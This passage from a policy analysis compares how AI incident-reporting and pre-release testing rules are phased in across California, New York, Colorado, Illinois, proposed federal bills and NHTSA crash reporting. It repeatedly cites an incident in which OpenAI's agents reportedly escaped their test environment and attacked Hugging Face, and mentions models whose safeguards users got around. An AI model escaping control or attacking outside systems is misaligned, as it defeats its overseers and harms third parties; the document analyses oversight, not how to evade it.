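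According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. The company says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. If SB 53 had covered the attack, the 15-day reporting period would presumably have started then, so overlooking the earlier signs would not have reduced OpenAI's time to report.

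The suit also contains the best available figure on how much developers leave out of their public statements. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI had disclosed 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but had told investigators of more than 80, so the public knew about a third of them at most. These were not 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. The figure also doesn't measure compliance, because SB 53 probably required OpenAI to report few or none of these incidents. OpenAI told CBS News, in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to address the problem, and that the suit singled it out over a challenge every major laboratory has identified.

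The money at stake looks modest. California is seeking $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. Courts can count violations in other ways, so the actual total could be much larger. The state also wants an injunction that would force OpenAI to change how it tests models, which would probably cost the company far more.

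California had fines in force throughout this period, yet the state appears to have learned about most of the incidents because the Attorney General asked. This fits the Korean case, where deferring investigations gave up more than deferring fines. It also suggests that a regulator should keep and use its power to demand documents during a reporting-only period. SB 53 gives the Office no authority to inspect a developer or demand its records, but a general consumer-protection law can supply the power to demand documents even where the AI law does not.

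### The first public summary

The number of reports the Office has received is not public, and the Act exempts the reports themselves from California's public records law. The first official information is due in a report to the Legislature on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The Office must then publish a summary every year.

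The summary must contain anonymized, aggregated information about the critical safety incidents the Office has reviewed. It must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Anonymity will be hard to preserve because there are so few frontier developers. If the Office reviewed two incidents in a year, almost any detail could identify the company.

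A total of zero would be hard to interpret, since developers might have had no qualifying incidents or might have concealed them. Starting on the same date, the Attorney General must produce a separate yearly summary of whistleblower reports, which offers a partial check. If employees reported incidents that their companies had not, comparing the two summaries might reveal the gap.

### Phasing the scope instead of the penalties

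California's narrow definition follows advice that Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned from academics after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended that the state first require reports about a small, tightly defined set of harms. The agency in charge would review the reports often, look for new kinds of risk and revise the criteria. Under this plan, the duty to report can carry fines from the start, while the state phases in the range of events it covers.

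Their reason was that overly broad criteria in other fields had buried important reports among trivial ones. A narrow list should also produce more consistent reports, because companies have less to interpret. The approach is fairer than a penalty-free period in one respect, since a company that conceals a death in the first month faces a fine, but nobody risks one over a borderline case the agency has yet to define.

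But the plan depends on widening the criteria later, which is difficult under SB 53 because it requires a new law. Bommasani and colleagues suggested that lawmakers consider letting the agency widen the criteria itself, but the Office can make regulations only to accept federal reporting rules in place of the state's own. The California Department of Technology must recommend updates to some definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027, but its review covers which models and developers fall under the Act, not what counts as an incident. The department stopped accepting public comments at the end of May 2026, more than a month before the Hugging Face attack.

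The plan also assumes that an agency will learn from the first reports what it is missing. This works if reports about severe harms reveal new kinds of severe harm, but it works much less well for near misses, because a rule that excludes them yields no reports about them. California learned from Hugging Face's public account and its own investigation that its definition was too narrow.

The vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have been more likely to cover the attack because it would have required reports of incidents that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if no one was hurt. These included cases in which a model acted on its own initiative. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, says Newsom should have signed the earlier bill, according to Pho. Wiener has an interest in that conclusion, and SB 1047 also contained heavier duties that had little to do with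 incident reports, but events have supported his view on how to define an incident.

The Legislature may now take the second step. California has amended its data-breach law several times to cover more kinds of information as new threats appeared, and Bommasani and colleagues cite this as a precedent. The Next Web reports that OpenAI, which once fought SB 53, now wants the state to strengthen it. Varona (2026) reported in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* that on 18 November 2026 the state published recommendations for further legislation, including safety standards, continuing oversight of developers and emergency powers. In *Trust but Verify*, a study of how to put SB 53 into practice, Ziosi (2026) likewise concludes that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

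Legislators could combine the two kinds of phasing by keeping fines for the harms already on the list and adding a duty to report escapes and other near misses, with no penalty for the first year or two. Companies would have little to lose by reporting a doubtful case, and the state would learn which incidents the duty should cover before it fined anyone for failing to report.

### New York's later start

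New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act passed the legislature in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. Amendments in March 2026 brought it close to California's law. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* labels the time since 19 March 2026 a "grace period", but the Act takes effect only on 1 January 2027. New York has therefore delayed the reporting duty itself, so a developer that reports nothing in 2026 does not break the law.

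| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Application date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Register of large developers | None | Disclosure statement, renewed every two years |
| Specific whistleblower protection | Yes | No |

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, is the source for the deadline and the missing whistleblower protection. The lack of protection weakens New York's reporting duty, but California's protection is narrow. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices a problem must rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

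The disclosure statement is New York's main addition. From 2027, no large frontier developer may operate in the state without filing one that names the developer, its owners and its contact people. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year. That is a small sum for a large developer, but the statement takes almost no work to write, and the state can easily see who has not filed. The requirement should help New York avoid the problem EPA had with toxic chemical reports, when it did not know which factories had to file.

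When Governor Hochul signed the Act, her office announced that large developers could be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones if they fail to submit required reports or make false statements. The announcement came before the March amendments, but it described the version Hochul had agreed on with legislators.

### What New York cannot learn in 2026

The delay deprives New York of few public documents. Developers already publish frameworks and transparency reports because California requires them, and New York officials can read those. This also weakens the case for waiting, because companies have had most of the required documents since January 2026 and so need less time to prepare than they would for an entirely new law.

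SB 53 lets California share confidential incident reports with its governor, its legislature, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies", which probably means California's own, so New York has no clear right to see them. California's first summary of the reports is due on the day New York's duties begin, too late to help New York design its forms or train its staff. If companies misunderstand New York's 72-hour deadline, officials will find out from real incidents, when penalties already apply.

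The later start also makes information about incidents in 2026 hard to recover. New York cannot argue for a look-back, as the European Commission can, because developers had no reporting duty that year. The state will probably never learn of an incident that a developer discovers and closes in November 2026.

The Hugging Face attack is a poor example of this loss, even though the company is based in New York City. New York uses California's definition of a critical safety incident, so the attack probably would not have had to be reported even if the Act had already applied. Unless legislators change the definition, a similar attack in 2027 may also go unreported.

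New York could have started the law in stages, requiring disclosure statements in the summer of 2026 and incident reports in January 2027. The state would then have had a list of developers, and a contact at each, when incident reporting began. A federal law that displaces state rules could still make these preparations useless, which may be one reason to move more slowly.

### Colorado and the right to correct a breach

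Colorado has combined a delay of the whole duty with a cure period. Its 2024 AI law concerned discrimination by systems that help make important decisions, such as who gets a job or a loan. It required developers to tell the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that a system had caused discrimination. Legislators postponed the start of these duties from February to June 2026. They rewrote the law in 2026, and the new version gives companies a cure period.

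A cure period makes sense for much of what such a law requires. If a lender has not told applicants that software helped to assess them, it can start within weeks of a warning, and future applicants benefit fully. But an incident report loses most of its value while the regulator waits for it.

A permanent cure right also gives companies little incentive to report. Suppose that a report costs a company $200,000 and that the regulator has a 10% chance of discovering a concealed incident. Staying silent has an expected cost of only $20,000, because the company has to report only if the regulator discovers the incident and sends a warning. In general, if a report costs c and the probability of discovery is p, silence has an expected cost of p × c, which is less than c whenever discovery is uncertain. The size of the fine does not affect this comparison, because a company that files after the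 warning never pays one. Reputation and lawsuits can change the result, as they can in a reporting-only period. But a reporting-only period ends on the same date for every company, while a permanent cure right protects each company until its first warning.

A legislature could avoid this by limiting the cure period to duties that a company can still usefully perform late, such as providing a missing notice or completing a document. The cure period would not cover failures to report an incident.

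### Illinois and outside evaluators

Illinois has taken a different approach to detection in SB 315, which requires independent evaluation of frontier models. CSIS described the bill as recently approved in an analysis that runs to June 2026, and in November Ziosi named Illinois and New York as places where SB 53 had inspired similar frameworks. Earlier versions of SB 53 and the RAISE Act also required independent evaluation, but legislators removed the requirement from both before they were finalized. California now only requires large developers to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators.

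Independent evaluation could do more for incident reporting than a higher fine. An evaluator who sees a developer's logs and test results may notice an escape that the developer missed or did not want to report, which raises p, even during a reporting-only period. How much this helps depends on what evaluators are allowed to see and whether they can tell the state what they find. An evaluator who tested only the finished model before release would have had little chance of noticing that OpenAI's agents had left their test environment.

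## United States federal checks on models before release

Congress has not passed a law that requires AI developers to report incidents or submit models for testing. Federal officials have relied on a voluntary testing scheme and export controls. Legislators have introduced bills that would require testing, reporting or both.

A government can phase in pre-release checks much as it phases in a duty to report. It can start by asking developers for early access to new models, so that its experts learn how to test them. It can then make access compulsory but leave the decision to release with the developer. Later, it can give officials the power to block a release, when they should know enough to use it sensibly. But delay can do more harm here than it does with reporting. A regulator can still learn something from a late report, but once a developer has published the weights of a dangerous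 model, nobody can recall every copy.

| Measure | Access or disclosure before release | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, June 2026 | Voluntary, up to 30 days before | None |
| Senator Warner's bill, July 2026 | Compulsory, at least 21 days before | None |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Compulsory | Only if the developer does not take part |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Public report, due by the day of release | Emergency orders |

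### A voluntary framework and a forced withdrawal

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It lets developers offer their most advanced models to the government for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). The order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing, as Mills (2026) notes in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*.

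Ten days later, the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, by sending it a letter that required export licences for them. Researchers had found that users could get around the models' safeguards. According to Mills, the United States had never before applied export controls directly to model weights. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. Besides the Anthropic case, it points out that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A developer that has watched a competitor lose its best products for 19 days may not treat a request for access as optional. Suppose a model earns $10 million a day and that refusing access carries a 5% chance of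 a similar letter. A 19-day withdrawal would cost $190 million, so refusing has an expected cost of $9.5 million, probably far more than the testing would cost. (These figures are invented.)

The opposing argument is that a developer who ignores the framework breaks no law. The letter relied on export law rather than the order, and it concerned one company and a specific weakness. A licensing system would also normally have published criteria and a deadline for decisions. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information, so outsiders could not tell which test results might lead to a letter.

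The order's disclaimer is accurate about the order but misleading about the government's overall position. Officials stopped a model without the procedures that make a licence predictable, and they did so ten days after the testing framework began, when they could hardly have learned much from it. They could therefore block models almost as soon as they had voluntary access to them, with no period of compulsory access in between.

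### Compulsory access without approval

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed the middle step in July 2026. The US Senate's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model, including its weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before release.

The NSA could then advise the developer but not order changes. A developer warned that its model helps attackers break into power stations could still release it on schedule. The bill also doesn't require developers to wait for the NSA to finish before releasing a model. King & Spalding point out that it doesn't specify what happens if 21 days are not enough or provide a process for settling disagreements over test results.

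Access could be useful even if developers ignore the advice. The NSA would have to let operators of critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water companies, test how unreleased models affect their systems. Three weeks' notice could give them time to fix some of the weaknesses that a new model would expose.

The bill has no reporting-only period or equivalent. Its access duty has no delayed start, and a developer that ignores it faces a fine of at least $100,000 a day. But whether a model counts as a frontier model depends on how well it performs at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board would work out how to measure this, and the Commerce Department would have 90 days to set up the board. During those months, developers would already face fines but would have to decide for themselves whether the law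 covered their models. A readiness trigger could fix this by starting the access duty when the board publishes its first evaluation method, or on a fixed date if that comes first.

The bill softens the fine with a seven-day cure period, but to cure the breach, the developer must both withdraw the model and give the NSA access. It would therefore lose sales while the model was off the market. A full cure may be impossible for a model with published weights, because users keep their copies.

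Developers would also have to enter each model in a public registry, but the bill sets a fine only for failing to give access and specifies no penalty for failing to register. The attorney general might still be able to enforce registration through the courts.

Incident reporting would remain voluntary, so a developer whose agents escaped from a test could legally keep that to itself. Within a year, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would open a reporting channel for companies, researchers and civil-society groups, and a public database that leaves out the names of those affected unless they consent. Under the bill's definition, a safety incident is any event that materially raises the risk of harm, which includes near misses.

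### No participation, no release

In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a stricter check. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would bar developers from deploying an advanced system without taking part in an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy. Violators would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, ten times Warner's minimum.

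MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) describes a bill that would require developers to disclose their training data, weights and architecture. MIRI, a research institute that considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival, supports the bill. A programme under the bill would study dangers such as loss of control and the use of AI in weapons. Within 360 days, Congress would receive a detailed plan for permanent oversight, which could include licensing or a new agency.

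This is a fairly pure example of phased enforcement. Developers would be penalised for staying out of the programme, but a poor test result would not itself stop a release. Congress would decide whether to add a power to block releases after seeing the evidence. The large fine makes sense because a voluntary programme would produce the least information about the developers with the most to hide.

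MIRI criticises the bill for not covering training or internal use. A check just before deployment would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face attack, which began in an internal test.

### The FRONTIER Act from the day of enactment

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, has the most detailed timetable. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July with five cosponsors, including the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would run most of the system.

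The Act's duties increase with the size of the developer. Every frontier developer must report incidents and publish a report on each new model. Large developers (those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years) must also publish a safety framework, hire an auditor and register. Very large developers (those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period) must also undergo continuing assessment by a licensed outside verifier.

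| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| On enactment | Reports on new models, fines and emergency powers begin; overlapping state rules end |
| By day 180 | The under secretary issues rules for frameworks and verifiers, and opens the incident reporting channel |
| By one year | Large developers publish frameworks, hire auditors and register |
| One year after the first suitable verifier gets a licence | Deadline for very large developers to hire a verifier |
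| By 1 January 2028 | The under secretary sends Congress and the President a first report on incidents |

If the Act became law on 1 March 2027, the reporting channel would have to open by 28 August, and developers' frameworks would be due on 1 March 2028. The first report on incidents would be due two months before the frameworks and might cover only four months of reports. It would contain anonymised totals, and the Act does not require the under secretary to publish it.

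The date in the last row is fixed, but the others depend on the date of enactment. If Congress passed the same text after 5 July 2027, the report on incidents could therefore be due before the channel for reporting them had to exist.

Some of the early duties also refer to documents that the Act requires only later. From the first day, a developer must publish a report on each new model by the time of its release, including the results of risk assessments carried out under the developer's framework. But the Act does not require developers to have a framework during the first year. A company without one could comply by publishing a thin report, while a more careful company that had already written a framework for California would have to disclose more.

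### A reporting duty without a channel

The FRONTIER Act gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once it has good reason to believe one occurred. The developer must report through a channel that the under secretary has 180 days to set up. The penalty clause has no delay and allows fines of up to $1 million for each day a violation continues.

A developer that discovered an incident on day 100 could therefore face a duty it had no way to perform. A court would probably not allow a fine. The reporting duty is "subject to" the subsection that creates the channel, which suggests that the duty starts only when the channel does. On this reading, the channel is a readiness trigger, though the Act does not use that term.

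The Act does not require developers to report incidents they discovered before the channel opened. The 72 hours for an incident discovered on day 100 would have run out on day 103, so the under secretary might never hear about it. If the under secretary missed the deadline for opening the channel, the period without mandatory reporting would grow, because the Act has no fallback date for starting the duty to report. Congress could avoid this by letting developers report by email in the meantime, as California did, or by requiring them to report earlier incidents within a month of the channel's opening.

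Regardless of the channel, a developer would have to warn a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This duty, and the fines for violating it, would apply from enactment.

The Act therefore has no reporting-only period in the strict sense. Developers would have no workable duty until the channel opened, and would face fines from that day. If the under secretary wanted a trial phase, the government would have to use enforcement discretion. State attorneys general could undermine that phase, since those who opt in to receive the reports can sue for the same penalties.

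Once these fines began, they would deter concealment much more than California's. Both laws cap fines at $1 million per violation, but the FRONTIER Act counts each day as a separate violation, so a developer that concealed an incident for a year could owe up to $365 million. With a 10% chance of discovery, the expected penalty would be as high as $36.5 million, enough to justify filing a report that costs $2 million. The same calculation for a single violation in California gave $100,000.

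The Act also defines an incident more broadly than California does. Loss of control counts even if it injures nobody, and so does any theft of model weights. The Hugging Face attack would probably have qualified, but the Act does not define "loss of control", and a developer might argue that an escape from a test environment does not count.

### Removing state rules before federal ones work

The Act would stop states from enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers for outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. States might be able to argue that the word "new" lets them keep existing laws. But Trahan's office said the bill would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

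The Act's ban on state rules would take effect on enactment, so it could end California's incident-reporting duty up to 180 days before the federal reporting channel opens. Until then, the only certain reporting duty would be the 24-hour warning to law enforcement. Developers would have to report less than they do now, which would defeat the purpose of the Act.

This looks like an oversight, and Congress could correct it by keeping each state rule in force until its federal replacement is operating. State rules on incident reports would stay until the federal channel opens, and those on frameworks until a year after enactment. Companies would object to following two sets of rules in turn, but the extra work would be small because large developers already comply with California's.

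### Waiting for the first verifier

The Act explicitly uses a readiness trigger for outside verification. Very large developers must hire a verifier within a year of the day the under secretary first licenses one with capacity for a client. If that licence came on day 270, the deadline would be day 635.

A trigger suits this duty better than a fixed date, because companies cannot hire licensed verifiers before any exist. To get a licence, an organisation must show that it is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan for assessing developers is adequate. Suitable applicants may be scarce, because much of the relevant expertise is inside the companies that verifiers would assess. To attract applicants, the Act protects licensed verifiers from most lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed.

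But the Act sets no deadline for the first licence. If nobody qualifies, or the under secretary is slow to decide, the duty does not start. The European Commission's original proposal for high-risk systems had a final date as well as a readiness trigger, and the FRONTIER Act would be safer with one too. Under the Act, the Government Accountability Office would report every year on the market for verifiers, which would reveal a delay but not end it.

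The trigger could also come too early, because a single verifier with room for one client starts the countdown for every very large developer. These companies might then compete for that verifier, which could raise its prices or lower its standards. A better condition would require licensed verifiers to have enough capacity for all of them.

### Suspending a model

Separately from the reporting rules, the Act would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power would cover development and internal use as well as release. The Act uses the same thresholds for a catastrophe as California's law.

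The secretary would begin with a provisional order. The developer would normally get a chance to respond and fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger is too urgent. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and the developer could request a hearing within the first ten days. The secretary could then issue a final order for 90 days and renew it after a new finding of danger. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who does so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

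These limits make the power hard to use as a routine licence. They also leave developers with little recourse at first, because courts cannot review a provisional order until a final one follows, except on constitutional claims. An unjustified order could stop a company's best model for more than a month before a judge looked at the evidence.

The Act provides the power to suspend a model well before it provides most of the information needed to use that power well. Verifiers must alert the secretary within 72 hours if they find an imminent catastrophic risk, but they might not start work for two years. Until then, the secretary would depend on news reports, government testers and, once the reporting channel opened, companies' own reports. This order is defensible for an emergency power, since a disaster could happen before the verifiers start work, but it would be much harder to justify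 for a power to refuse ordinary releases.

The clause would also limit federal actions like the one against Anthropic in June. It would make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A company could ask a court to set aside an export-control letter based mainly on that ground. The Commerce Department could still give a different reason, such as keeping a model away from a foreign military, so the protection might be weak.

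Other proposals allocate the power differently. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on the same day, would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). In September, Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies could challenge a decision in federal court, and that the negotiators disagreed over who should run the tests. Of the proposals before Congress, the Senate bill comes closest to the last stage of a deployment check.

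### Narrower reporting bills

In June 2026 a House Republican, apparently Nathaniel Moran of Texas, introduced a bill that would require developers of advanced systems to report serious safety failures and cybersecurity breaches to the federal government, according to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026). A federal reporting duty therefore had some Republican support before the Hugging Face attack made it urgent.

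Warner introduced a second bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, in September with fellow Democrats Brian Schatz and Andy Kim. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* links the bill to concern about rogue agents and to voters' growing anxiety about AI. On 24 September, Schatz and fellow Democrat Chris Coons joined Republicans Katie Britt and James Lankford in a separate transparency bill. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* that the Federal Trade Commission, the main consumer-protection agency, would enforce the bill's disclosure rules.

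### What happens to the bills in January 2027

None of these bills has become law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. Its sponsors can reintroduce it, but it must start from the beginning.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has made little progress since 2025. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* lists Warner's July bill only as introduced, and King & Spalding thought it unlikely to pass in its current form before the session ends. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. According to Saxena, Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a November hearing and that the bill could be part of a larger package that might reach a floor vote in December.

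The November elections changed those plans. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may advance it without Obernolte. Her version would require reports of more kinds of incidents, add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build new models, and override only state laws less strict than the federal one. Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, is in line to chair the committee that handles the bill, according to *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (Keith, 2026).

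Trahan's change may not close the gap in incident reporting. California's duty has a longer deadline and a narrower definition than the federal one, so it would count as less strict and could still end on the day of enactment. Only delaying the start of the override would prevent this.

Even with a majority, Democrats would need at least four Republican votes in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. In September, President Trump dismissed AI company leaders' calls for regulation and called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, including about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. There are openings for bipartisan legislation, but its scope and timing are uncertain,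 according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

The need for Republican votes could favour a staged law. Incident reporting and compulsory access for testing have had supporters in both parties, while a general power to block releases would probably be harder for legislators who distrust regulation to accept. But a compromise that keeps the override of state laws and postpones the federal duties would leave the country with less reporting than it has now, so the timing of each provision deserves as much attention as its content.

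## Automated driving: crash reports before a safety standard

Congress has not required AI developers to report incidents, but since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, has required reports of crashes involving cars with AI that can steer and control their speed. This sequence is the reverse of a reporting-only period, because NHTSA could seek fines for missing reports from the start but still has no standard for how well these systems must drive.

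Companies can still face consequences for what they report, because a crash report can be the first step towards a recall. Manufacturers must recall vehicles with a defect that poses an unreasonable safety risk, and NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) calls the reporting order an enforcement tool.

### Three weeks from order to first report

In December 2020, NHTSA called for comments in its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) as it began looking for a way to define and measure the safety of automated driving. It started collecting crash reports before it had found one. On 29 June 2021, it issued *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) to 108 companies. They included carmakers, electronics firms, ride-hailing companies and software developers, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated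 Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021).

An existing statute let NHTSA order anyone to file reports, so it needed no new law. Companies had to report crashes they learned of ten days or more after receiving the order. NHTSA's *Summary Report* on driver assistance dates the first report to 20 July, three weeks after the order and three weeks before the reporting portal opened.

Until then, NHTSA had learned of such crashes from the news, the police or companies that chose to report them. An older early-warning rule was little help. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026) explains that manufacturers filed reports under that rule only every three months, and only if someone had alleged a defect. The reports did not show whether a vehicle had an automated system.

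The order covers two kinds of technology:

- A Level 2 driver assistance system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, can steer and control speed at the same time, but the driver must pay attention throughout.
- An automated driving system, such as the one in Waymo's robotaxis, does all the driving, at least in some conditions.

The duty to report applies only to the companies that NHTSA names, currently 106. A named company cannot claim that it didn't know about the duty, as some of the small factories that missed the toxic chemical rules perhaps could. But a new developer has no duty to report until NHTSA notices it and adds it to the list.

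### What triggers a report

A company must report a sufficiently serious crash on a public road if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. This window allows for the time a driver needs to take back control and covers crashes in which the system switched off just beforehand. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a failed attempt to switch the system on also counts.

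The reporting deadline runs from when the company has "notice" of the crash. Notice includes information from any source, such as a signal from the car, a customer's complaint, a lawsuit or a news story. The company must report even if it has not verified the facts. California could use this definition to specify when a developer "discovers" an AI incident.

NHTSA has amended the order three times. The first amendment, in August 2021, introduced the portal without changing the substance. The other two changed the deadlines.

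| Result of the crash | From 2021 | From May 2023 | From June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user hit | 1 day | 1 day | 5 days |
| Air bag deployment | 1 day | 5 days | 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away, automated driving | 1 day | 5 days | 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away, driver assistance | 1 day | 5 days | No report |
| Lesser damage, automated driving | Following month | Following month | Following month, with exceptions |

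The exceptions in the last row cover damage of up to $1,000 when another vehicle hit the automated one. The 2023 changes also revised the definition of when a system is "engaged" (Walters and Watkins, 2023, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*).

The agency based these changes partly on its experience with the reports. Companies had complained that a one-day deadline forced them to keep staff available on weekends and holidays. NHTSA found that it often did not follow up for several days anyway, and that companies usually contacted it directly about the most notable crashes. Regulators can evidently learn what to ask for while penalties are in force.

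NHTSA was slow to act on what it learned, however. By December 2021, NHTSA (2021) had decided to change the one-day rule for crashes that led only to a tow-away or an air bag deployment, but the new deadline did not take effect for another 17 months. Meanwhile, companies risked fines for missing a deadline that the agency no longer thought necessary. A notice of enforcement discretion limited to that deadline would have solved the problem without suspending any other penalty.

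The 2025 amendment also ended the monthly statements in which companies confirmed that they had nothing to report. NHTSA estimates that dropping these and some other requirements saves companies 5,639 hours a year. But with the statements, a company that hid a crash had to lie in writing. Without them, NHTSA cannot tell from its own records whether a company that reported nothing had no crashes or failed to report them. An AI regulator overseeing only a few developers could require such statements with little burden.

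### An order that depends on the agency

In December 2024, Donald Trump's transition team recommended repealing the order and called the data collection excessive, according to a Reuters investigation summarised in Engadget's *Trump’s team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes*. Sources close to Tesla's executives told Reuters that the company despised the requirement. NHTSA kept the order but narrowed it four months later.

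The current version lasts until April 2028. NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation, which would be harder for a later administration to remove.

A lapse in paperwork may also have created an accidental reporting-only period in 2026. American agencies need approval from the White House budget office to collect information from the public, and nobody has to answer a request without a valid approval number. NHTSA received a three-year approval on 6 March 2023. In late May 2026, NHTSA asked in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) for the "reinstatement" of a "previously approved" collection, which suggests that the approval had expired. But a supporting document from the same month calls the collection "currently approved", so it is unclear whether the approval lapsed. If it did, a company could have argued that NHTSA had no right to fine it for ignoring the order during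 those weeks.

### The price of silence

A company that fails to report on time, fully or truthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. Concealing one crash for a year could therefore cost almost $10.2 million. With a 10% chance of discovery, the expected penalty would be about $1 million.

NHTSA estimates that an average report takes two hours and costs $253 in staff time. At that cost, almost any chance that an unreported crash will be discovered makes reporting worthwhile. A serious crash costs much more to report, because the report could lead to a defect investigation, a recall or a lawsuit. But a serious crash is also more likely to be discovered than most AI incidents, because it usually leaves a police report and often has witnesses. NHTSA checks police reports, news stories and consumer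 complaints for crashes that companies should have reported.

A company can file a crash report and still hide important facts, as Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, did in 2023. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise told NHTSA about the crash promptly but left the dragging out of its first reports.

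In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and to give the agency additional information about its operations for at least two years. That November, the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, and in return prosecutors agreed to drop the charge if it met their conditions for three years.

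Cruise's other losses (L in the incentive formula) were far larger than its $2 million in fines (F). California suspended its driverless permits three weeks after the crash, partly because officials believed Cruise had withheld video of the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Neither the prospect of fines nor the prospect of other losses led Cruise to describe the crash fully in its first reports. AI regulators should not assume that a penalty for missing reports will make the reports complete, and they need access to logs or video to check them.

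In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into late reporting by Tesla after finding numerous reports of crashes that had happened several months earlier or more. At the time, the order required companies to report a crash within one or five days of receiving notice of it, depending on severity. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

That explanation may not excuse the delay. If a car sent Tesla a crash signal that nobody looked at, the company arguably had notice, because the definition of notice covers information received in any form from an internal source. If the fault stopped the signal from arriving, the reporting period may not have started until Tesla heard about the crash another way. At the current daily penalty rate, a report four months late could cost up to $3.3 million.

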